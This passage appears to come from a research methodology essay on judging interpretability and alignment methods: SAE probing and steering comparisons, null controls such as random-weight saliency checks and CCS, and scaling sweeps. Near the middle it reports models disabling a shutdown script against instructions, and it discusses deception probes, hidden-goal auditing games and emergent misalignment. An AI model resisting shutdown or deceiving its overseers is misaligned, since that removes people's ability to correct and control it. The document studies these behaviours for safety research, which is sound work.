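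The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution.

Probes that used a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 directions, they fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Five or more directions were usually enough to get close to the linear probe, but a gap generally remained.

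The team then checked whether its choice of training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. It had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's real conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter in chat. The team trained new SAEs on conversations and also fine-tuned the old ones. The two approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap.

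In another check, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the probe was no longer limited to a few directions. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored lower than the ordinary linear probe, by 0.048 when it used the original SAEs and by 0.039 when it used the fine-tuned ones. On familiar prompts the gap was less than 0.003. This suggests that the SAEs had discarded some of the information about harmful intent, so choosing the directions more cleverly might not have been enough, although the result isn't a strict upper limit on how well an SAE-based probe could do.

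The test was less fair to SAEs in one respect. The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best match it, and the experiment couldn't have shown an advantage for SAEs. A team that runs its baseline first can notice this and switch to harder prompts. Keeping only the prompts that the baseline got wrong, however, would bias the comparison against the baseline.

SAEs did help find mistakes in the data. While looking at which directions best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, because the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions, without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment.

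That presumably helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. So SAEs contributed to the result that counted against them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this but think they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

### 113 more datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their baselines were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, and they tried ten settings for each. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

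With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because a probe sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, since an ordinary probe needs little help when data are plentiful. They then tried harder conditions in which they thought a small set of meaningful directions should be an advantage:

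| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% of the examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted prompts | Eight datasets with, for example, translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

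One of the tasks with shifted prompts was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE direction did this almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The direction didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it was mostly tracking the English words rather than the concept of a living room.

Some results favoured SAEs at first. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones when the probes used each direction's highest strength across the prompt instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of their datasets, the share where SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

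But the baseline was still looking only at the last token. The researchers gave it access to the whole prompt too, using a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{x}_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{x}_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{x}_i}}$$

The simple probe described earlier gives each of the $n$ tokens the same weight, $1/n$. The stronger baseline learns a second set of numbers, $\mathbf{q}$, that determines the weights $a_j$. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% against this baseline. More than half of the SAE's apparent advantage came from using the whole prompt, which doesn't require an SAE.

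The same thing happened when the researchers looked for mistakes in data. One SAE direction seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. When three language models voted on a sample of the sentences, the results differed from about 25% of the labels. The researchers then found that ordinary logistic regression also found bad labels. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, SAE directions led them to notice that the AI text more often ended with a full stop. Again, logistic regression turned out to respond to punctuation too.

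SAEs kept a small part of their lead here. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE direction matched the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. SAE directions are also quicker to interpret, because they can be looked up on Neuronpedia. To get the punctuation result from logistic regression, the researchers had to search millions of tokens for text that activated the probe.

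Kantamneni and colleagues may have favoured the baselines by running their main experiments on layer 20, which they chose because the baselines did best there. An SAE might represent some concepts more cleanly at another layer. They also admit that even a list of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

Their study isn't fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both and the main experiments in both used Google DeepMind's SAEs.

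### Steering, and a reply in 2026

Supporters of SAEs also hoped to use them for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. If an SAE has a direction for baseball, adding it to the activations should make the model write about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods at steering and at detecting concepts in text, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

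They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's list for Google DeepMind's SAEs, so every concept came with an SAE direction that was supposed to represent it. The other methods had to learn each concept from 144 examples, many of them written by a language model at a cost of less than a cent per concept. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation in examples without the concept from the average in examples with it:

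$$\mathbf{w} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without}}$$

The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to its activations. A multiple that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the model stop following instructions. For each concept and method, they chose the best multiple using half of the test instructions and measured the result on the other half.

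A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. If the concept is baseball, for example, a fluent answer that never mentions baseball scores zero, as does one that only repeats the word.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
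| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE direction from the list | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to mention a concept worked far better than steering its activations. Difference in means beat SAEs at both detecting and steering concepts. SAEs steered better than linear probes, but the probes were far better at detection.

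The second SAE row shows roughly the best the SAE could do. Wu and colleagues gave it an advantage by choosing whichever direction best separated the labelled training examples. For detection, this closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. The SAEs usually had a direction that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one listed under that concept's description. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor scores partly reflect bad descriptions, which language models wrote automatically.

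The researchers chose directions for detecting a concept, and a direction that responds to baseball doesn't necessarily make the model write about it, so the ceiling applies only to detection. Choosing the direction this way didn't help with steering, but that doesn't rule out the descriptions as the problem there.

The word-counting row is a check on how easy the task is. A classifier that ignores the model's activations and just counts words did nearly as well as the best SAE direction, so the detection examples must have been fairly easy to recognise from vocabulary alone, probably because a language model had written many of them on request.

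In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on the bad descriptions. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag posts by topic. For each SAE direction, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for a matching tag. They dropped rare tags and directions with little influence on the model's output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. They steered with these directions and scored the results using AxBench.

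SAE steering came close to the LoRA score on several of the sites, but it still scored below prompting. This is the best 2026 result for SAEs in this area, and Jørgensen and Hansen call it a partial rebuttal.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair by the standards above, because the LoRA score came from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA would probably have improved too if someone had rerun it. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that simpler concepts can't be the whole explanation, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears.

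Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all SAE directions, while they tuned the strength for each one. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the best strength for each concept separately in AxBench. The disagreement may not matter much. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with randomly chosen directions and kept the original Neuronpedia descriptions, they got scores similar to AxBench's, so the improvement seems to come from the new labels and the selection of directions.

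This selection limits what the result means in practice. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and asked whether the SAE could steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the SAE and kept the concepts it matched best. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some directions steer well once someone works out what they represent, which supports the premise that a model's activations contain usable concepts. But their result doesn't help someone steer towards a concept that the SAE doesn't match well. The main evidence against SAEs from the same year came from Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on the usual metrics.

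### What Google DeepMind did next

In March 2025, the team announced that it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It planned instead to compare models before and after training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues found the small number of clear successes more worrying than any single failure. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

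SAEs had a few successes. They had beaten other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in code, but Smith and colleagues considered this a niche case. A later study found that SAEs made better detectors of personal information, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

The wider change came in December 2025. Nanda describes it as a move from reverse-engineering whole networks to research with a more direct effect on safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that ambitious reverse-engineering is still a reasonable bet, but that people should judge it, like any other approach, by what it achieves on tasks. The team says that without such tasks it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs with any confidence.

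In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs were also no better than the simple steering method at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. The Google DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this easier.

The post also recommends trying the simplest methods first and moving to complicated ones only when those fail, which the team calls method minimalism. The team thinks interpretability researchers, itself included, are too fond of fancy techniques. The post's main example is an investigation into why models sometimes resist being shut down.

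In that experiment, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and runs a command to get each new one. It learns that the computer will shut it down before it finishes them all. The model can access the shutdown script, and models sometimes disable it, even after reading an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looks like an AI trying to preserve itself, which is one of the behaviours safety researchers worry about most.

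Studying the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken a lot of work, so the team began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Gemini seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it sometimes chose the problems. The team tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini then allowed the shutdown every time, so the team ended the investigation without studying its internals.

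The change to the prompt is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect why it acts. It settled the question for Gemini in this setting, but Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The team at Google DeepMind couldn't examine those models and could only guess that models trained for coding treat the script as another puzzle. A more complicated method might be worth the extra effort for Codex, because the simple explanation has already failed there.

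### Discovery is a different job

The best defence of SAEs is that these comparisons tested them on the wrong task. In a probing comparison, someone has already named the concept and collected examples of it. Wu and colleagues note that the supervised methods that beat SAEs all require someone to specify the concept in advance. Because SAEs don't require this, a person looking through their directions may find something nobody thought to look for.

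Researchers studying why models make things up found some SAE directions that respond to people and things the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Steering with these directions could make a model invent an answer where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. Nobody had labelled a dataset of which facts the model could recall, so there was no probe to compare with. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that SAEs are a powerful tool for this sort of discovery, but that researchers do better to build a dataset once they know what they are looking for.

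Discovery also needs a baseline, because people can discover things in simpler ways, such as reading transcripts, asking the model questions, or looking for text that activates a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the probe method works but is limited, since a probe reveals only one broad pattern where an SAE can separate several.

The closest thing to a fair comparison so far is an auditing game, in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. SAEs have helped players win. But in one such game the players also had a dataset containing some of the documents used to implant the goal, so the SAEs may have served partly as a text search, and an ordinary search tool might have done as well.

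A better version would give two groups of auditors the same models and the same number of hours, and let only one group use SAEs. This would also make failures more informative. If the group with SAEs finds nothing, the hidden goal may just have been too hard to find, but we could rule that out if the other group found it by asking the model questions.

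## Null controls: does the effect vanish when its supposed cause is removed?

A method can beat every baseline for reasons other than its premise. To check for this with a null control, the team removes or randomizes the ingredient that supposedly causes the effect, then repeats the same measurement. The ingredient mattered if the score falls to chance, but if it stays high, the original score wasn't evidence for the premise.

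### Saliency maps from random networks

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much a slight change to it would change the classifier's score for a label such as "bird". By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways to draw these maps, and often judged them by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all.

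"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that highlight which parts of an image influence a network's output. It took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input and redrawing the maps after each step. By the end, none of the trained weights remained. The simple gradient maps for a photograph of a bird changed, as they should. But guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values while computing the gradient, still produced maps showing the same bird.

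In a second control, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. A network can memorise random labels, but it then does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. They compare this control to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If an explanation stays the same afterwards, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

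The maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that outlines shapes in an image without using any trained network. People who see an outlined bird next to the word "bird" tend to assume the network relied on the bird.

For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Maps from integrated gradients, another popular method, still showed a visible bird after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their values stayed similar. But when the researchers included whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. A team should therefore specify the similarity measure in its kill criterion.

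### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which directions are active for a given activation and how strongly, and the decoder holds the directions themselves. The researchers trained three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
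- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions can move a little, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder version, what triggers each direction stays random, apart from a threshold.

At about 12 GPU-hours each, the three controls add a day and a half to the training of a new SAE.

The researchers then ran tests that people commonly use to show that SAEs work. For interpretability, one language model describes what a direction responds to, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. For probing, a classifier uses the single direction that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews. For causal editing, the researchers change the SAE's values for "Paris" so that the model's output places Paris in Japan, and check that it still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

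The best handicapped versions came close to fully trained SAEs on all three tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these scores don't all come from the same version, as the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
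| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(Variance explained measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 being perfect.)

A useful way to read such a table is to ask how much of the score above chance survives:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{score of the control} - \text{chance}}{\text{score of the real method} - \text{chance}}$$

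Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing task, so the frozen decoder version keeps nearly 90% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen encoder version keeps a bit over 60%.

The lower figure is arguably the relevant one for probing, because a probe uses how strongly each direction is active. That depends only on the encoder, which is fully trained in the frozen decoder version. Interpretability scores also depend on what activates a direction. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of directions scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training the encoder clearly helps, but a probe using random triggers still gets more than halfway from guessing to the trained score. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance.

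How close the handicapped versions came to the trained SAE depends on which ones are compared. Across two types of SAE, three model layers and five handicapped versions (some used a different kind of random start), the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Many of those wins were against weak versions. The trained SAE was significantly better than the highest-scoring handicapped version in only one of the six combinations of SAE type and layer for probing, and in none for causal editing. That second comparison favors the handicapped versions, because the best one is chosen after the scores are known, and with three training runs per version it could easily miss a modest difference.

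### Do SAEs learn little, or can the tests not tell?

These results could mean either that SAEs learn very little about a model's real concepts or that they learn a lot that these tests can't detect.

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data give some support to the first reading. Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic setting, some directions appeared in one of every 16 activations and others in fewer than one in 300,000. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each activation, recovered 43%. It had also recovered the 99.9% mentioned earlier, in the easier setting.

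TopK's success shows that SAEs can recover true directions, at least in artificial data. The researchers dismiss this success as a product of the simplified setup, because handicapped TopK versions did nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. That doesn't quite follow, because if these tests can't distinguish a good SAE from a bad one, they can't show that TopK fails on real activations either.

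The second reading has better support, and a short calculation shows why. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any particular true direction is at most

$$e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2 / 2} \approx 10^{-320}$$

Even with 73,728 tries, the chance is below $10^{-315}$. The soft-frozen version can't move its directions beyond that limit, so it almost certainly can't learn any given true direction. Yet it matches the trained SAE at causal editing, so a high score on that test can't show that an SAE has found the model's own directions.

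Korznikov and colleagues now defend this reading. In the abstract of their February 2026 preprint, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract, they say instead that current measures can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and they call their paper a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The evidence that SAEs are less useful than their supporters hoped comes mainly from the comparisons with linear probes and other simple methods.

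None of the three versions randomizes the language model itself, which would be the closest equivalent of what Adebayo and colleagues did. Korznikov and colleagues note that other researchers have tried this and found SAE features even in transformers with random weights. An agenda for reading a model's thoughts needs to pass both kinds of test, because freezing the SAE only tests whether the SAE's own training matters, and it takes a randomized language model to test whether the features reflect anything the model has learned.

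### Finding what a model knows without labels

A control can also add something that the method ought to ignore. Researchers tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) this way. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS as a method for finding out what a language model "knows" without labelled answers. Such a method would be valuable for questions that people can't answer themselves. Its premise is that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features in a model satisfy.

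The researchers write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations. They subtract the average activation for each kind of ending, so that the words "yes" and "no" don't dominate. Then they train a linear probe to give a probability $p^+$ that the first version is true and $p^-$ that the second is true, by minimising

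$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term rewards probabilities that add up to one. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by answering 50% to everything.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also ran a control in which they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found knowledge in the model that did not depend on the model's answers.

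Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) began with a theoretical argument against the premise in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe could ignore truth and report only whether the question has an even number of words, setting $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ if it does and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the formula would then be exactly zero, which is the best possible score. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions, so consistency can't distinguish truth from those other properties.

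The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. So the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS should still have classified the reviews as positive or negative, but its accuracy fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly instead.

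Real data is unlikely to have the word "banana" added at random, so the next version was more natural. The prompt said that Alice, an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice always answering questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but still did well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers in this version.

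Farquhar and colleagues also examined what happens without the consistency rules credited for CCS's success. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using the consistency rules. It made much the same predictions as CCS, and the two agreed more often than unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. An earlier analysis had found that a PCA-based method was 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore came from comparing the two versions of each question, and the consistency rules added little.

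Probes trained on labels did well throughout, so the models did have internal knowledge of what is true. The assumption that failed was that a method could find this knowledge without labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an implicit assumption of CCS, that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between the "yes" and "no" endings is removed. This may well be true in many ordinary datasets, which would explain why the method looked good at first.

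Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a better consistency rule would help, because a capable model probably represents what many different people believe, and those beliefs are consistent too. They present this as speculation, and their experiments cover only the methods that existed in 2023.

### Deceptive intent or false statements?

Probes trained with labels need controls too. Several groups have trained probes to detect when a model is lying on purpose. But deceptive examples usually contain false statements, dramatic situations and villains, and a probe could learn to detect any of these instead.

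*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues for higher standards of evidence in research on humanlike misbehaviour such as deception. It tests two published probes on prompts that keep the surface features of deception but involve no intent to deceive. In some, the user asks for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", so the model says false things openly. In others, the model plays an alien or a medieval peasant who gets things wrong out of ignorance. In the rest, it translates or paraphrases a deceptive line, or recites it like an actor rehearsing a scene.

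Two probes for deceptive intent often fired when there was no such intent, so they seem to respond at least partly to falsehood or to the kind of scene in which people lie. According to Gupta and colleagues, the original developers had already acknowledged that their probes could be picking up topics related to deception.

A company that wants to flag conversations for a person to check could tolerate some false alarms about sarcasm. But an agenda that promises to detect scheming needs a probe that can separate a lie from an honest mistake, and a high score on the usual datasets doesn't show that it can. Some of the labels can also be questioned, since a model pretending to be a peasant may not be honest in every sense. The translation prompts avoid this problem, because a translator who faithfully translates a lie isn't lying.

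Gupta and colleagues ran another control for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one expressing unpopular tastes in art and design and the other about bodily waste. Even so, 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent responses, respectively, were misaligned. A 6% rate after training on harmful data is therefore very little evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment, though a 40% rate would be a real effect that needs explaining.

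The comparison only works if both groups are scored the same way. When the researchers rescored one set of answers with different AI judges and cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A team that took its null rate from another paper could easily mistake a difference in scoring for an effect.

### Designing a control for a new agenda

The first step is to complete the sentence "this works because of...". The second is to remove that one thing and leave the rest alone. Here is how it might look for the main examples:

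| Agenda | What the premise credits | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs | Directions that match the model's own concepts | Freeze the directions at random values, or randomize the model |
| Debate | An opponent who challenges the argument | Let one AI argue alone, at the same length |
| Weak-to-strong training | What the strong model already knows | Replace the strong student with a second copy of the weak model |
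| Deception probes | Intent to deceive | Use false statements made without that intent |

Suppose a judge in a debate experiment gets 60% of questions right alone and 75% after a debate. The team then has a single AI argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge gets 72%. Measured from the judge's unaided accuracy rather than from chance, 12 of the 15 points gained, or 80%, remain without an opposing AI. Most of the benefit came from hearing the relevant facts, and the argument between the two AIs added only three points.

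A null control can remove more than the supposed cause. In weak-to-strong training, a strong student with random weights, modeled on the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, would learn almost nothing from a few thousand examples, so the real method would beat it whatever the reason for its success. A second copy of the weak model is a better control. It has ordinary language skills and can average out its supervisor's random mistakes, but it has no extra knowledge. If it also improves on its supervisor, that part of the gain doesn't depend on the student being stronger.

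The level of chance may not be obvious either. One way to check an SAE is to train it twice from different random starts and see whether the directions match. Two sets of random directions will also match to some extent, because each direction is scored on its closest match among thousands. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every such score next to the score for random directions. In its short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the match between directions was still within 1.5% of the random level.

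The number of times a team should rerun a randomized control depends on how long each run takes. If the real method beats all $B$ reruns, the probability of that happening by chance is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 19 reruns. Linear probes train quickly enough to make this easy, and Farquhar and colleagues used 50 random starts for each method. For SAEs that take 12 hours each, 19 reruns would take more than nine days on one GPU. About three reruns can be enough if the scores barely vary between runs.

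The team should also run the test on a case where the premise is known to be true, as Korznikov and colleagues did with artificial data. If the score is low there too, a low score on the real problem is weak evidence against the premise. As with any other kill criterion, the team should decide beforehand what share of the effect would have to survive the null control for it to discard the result.

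### What a passed control leaves open

Passing a null control rules out one rival explanation, but researchers often conclude more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights check to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. But the check only shows that the maps depend on the weights, and meaningless noise computed from the weights would also pass.

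Randomizing a network's weights can also change more than the researcher intended. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A saliency map could then change because of this noise and pass the check even if it revealed little about what the trained network had learned.

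Once a control becomes well known, people design methods to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) appeared within a year of the original paper. Its modified maps lose the outline of the digit or bird when the network is random, which is an improvement. But passing is weaker evidence when a method was designed to pass, so the earlier advice to hold back a second measure also applies to controls.

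CCS is the clearest warning. It passed the control with wrongly answered questions, which ruled out the explanation that the probe was just copying the model's output. It then failed the control with Alice, which tested a different explanation that its inventors hadn't tried. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion, and may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" after her name matches the one at the end of the prompt. CCS fails under either explanation, since neither involves the review, but building a detector for characters' beliefs from this result would require another control first.

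## Small scaling sweeps: does the premise get truer or falser as models grow?

A method can pass its null controls and beat every baseline on one small model, and still fail on the stronger systems the agenda is meant for. A result at one model size measures the effect at that size but doesn't show whether it grows or shrinks as models scale. If weak supervision recovers 40% of the performance gap in a small student, larger students might recover 80% or nothing.

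A scaling sweep repeats the same experiment over a range of small model sizes or budgets to see which way the result moves. It requires several models that differ by large factors, but none of them has to be a frontier model.

### Running a sweep

The team first chooses what to vary. The premise may be about model size, which is the obvious choice, or about something else, such as training compute or the gap between a supervisor and its student. These variables are easy to confuse. Giving the same supervisor a larger student changes both the student's size and the gap, so the team needs to test a grid of supervisor-student pairs to separate their effects.

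Everything except model size should stay the same, including the data, the prompts and the measure. The team then fits a trend, usually against the logarithm of size, and writes down a prediction for one larger model before running it. Burns and colleagues did something similar in their weak-to-strong experiments. They checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

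Suppose a method beats its baseline by 12 points at 0.1 billion parameters, 8 points at 1 billion and 4 points at 10 billion. The advantage falls by 4 points with each tenfold increase, so if that trend continues, it will be gone at 100 billion.

How far to trust that prediction depends on the noise. Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of size in billions, so the three measurements are at −1, 0 and 1 and the prediction is at $x_0 = 2$. If each of the $k$ measurements has a standard error of $\sigma$, the standard error of the predicted value is

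$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 3$ points, this is $3\sqrt{1/3 + 4/2} \approx 4.6$, and the 95% interval is about ±9 points. So the method could have a large advantage or do serious harm at 100 billion parameters. Even the decline is uncertain, because the slope is −4 ± 4.2 points per tenfold increase.

Nine times as many runs at every size would cut each standard error to 1 point and the interval to about plus or minus 3. A team that only cares about an advantage of 5 points could then stop. Repeating only the two smaller sizes would avoid the largest model, which uses most of the compute, but would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 8. Noise in the largest model matters most because the prediction is a weighted sum of the three measurements, with weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 from smallest to largest. Adding a single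 measurement at 0.01 billion parameters would narrow the interval slightly more, to plus or minus 7, if the same line holds for a model that small.

The check on the held-out model is noisy too. If the team measures the advantage at 100 billion with another standard error of 3 points, any result between −11 and 11 points would be consistent with the original prediction. Hardly any plausible result could contradict it, so the team should do the extra runs before treating the check as a test.

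These intervals also depend on the trend being a straight line. If the advantage instead shrinks by 42% with each tenfold increase in model size, it would be 12.6, 7.3 and 4.2 points at the three sizes, which differ from the measurements by well within the noise. On that curve, the advantage is still 2.4 points at 100 billion parameters and never reaches zero. More runs at the same sizes would be a slow way to tell the curve from the line.

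### Small models need more tuning

Using the same training settings for every model size can be a mistake, because settings that suit one model may be poor for another. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning small language models need. They fitted a curve to the best loss (the error in predicting text) they could reach with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, then checked it on larger models, up to 268 million.

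No trend was visible with four training settings per model size. Sixteen settings were too few to estimate the trend reliably, and with 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly. An accurate curve required 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of settings came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

This could create a false trend in an alignment sweep. Suppose a team tunes its own method carefully but the baseline carelessly. Careless tuning hurts small models most, so the method's lead would start large and shrink with size, as in the invented example, even if the premise held equally well at every size. Lourie and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Fitting a probe to an existing model is probably less sensitive to tuning, but the team should still check that the baseline is well tuned at the smallest size.

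Small runs need very little compute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as about 865 runs at 34 million.

Even with good tuning, Lourie and colleagues advise against extrapolating far. Curves they fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further out. They also compared two transformer designs. The design that did worse at the tested sizes was projected to overtake the other eventually if each had its own minimum loss, but never if both had the same minimum. They trust the comparison most near the sizes they tested.

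### Weak-to-strong generalization as the model case

The 2023 weak-to-strong study by Burns and colleagues is still a good example of a sweep that tests an alignment premise. They paired supervisors and students from the GPT-4 family, with training compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the fraction of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling that the student closes.

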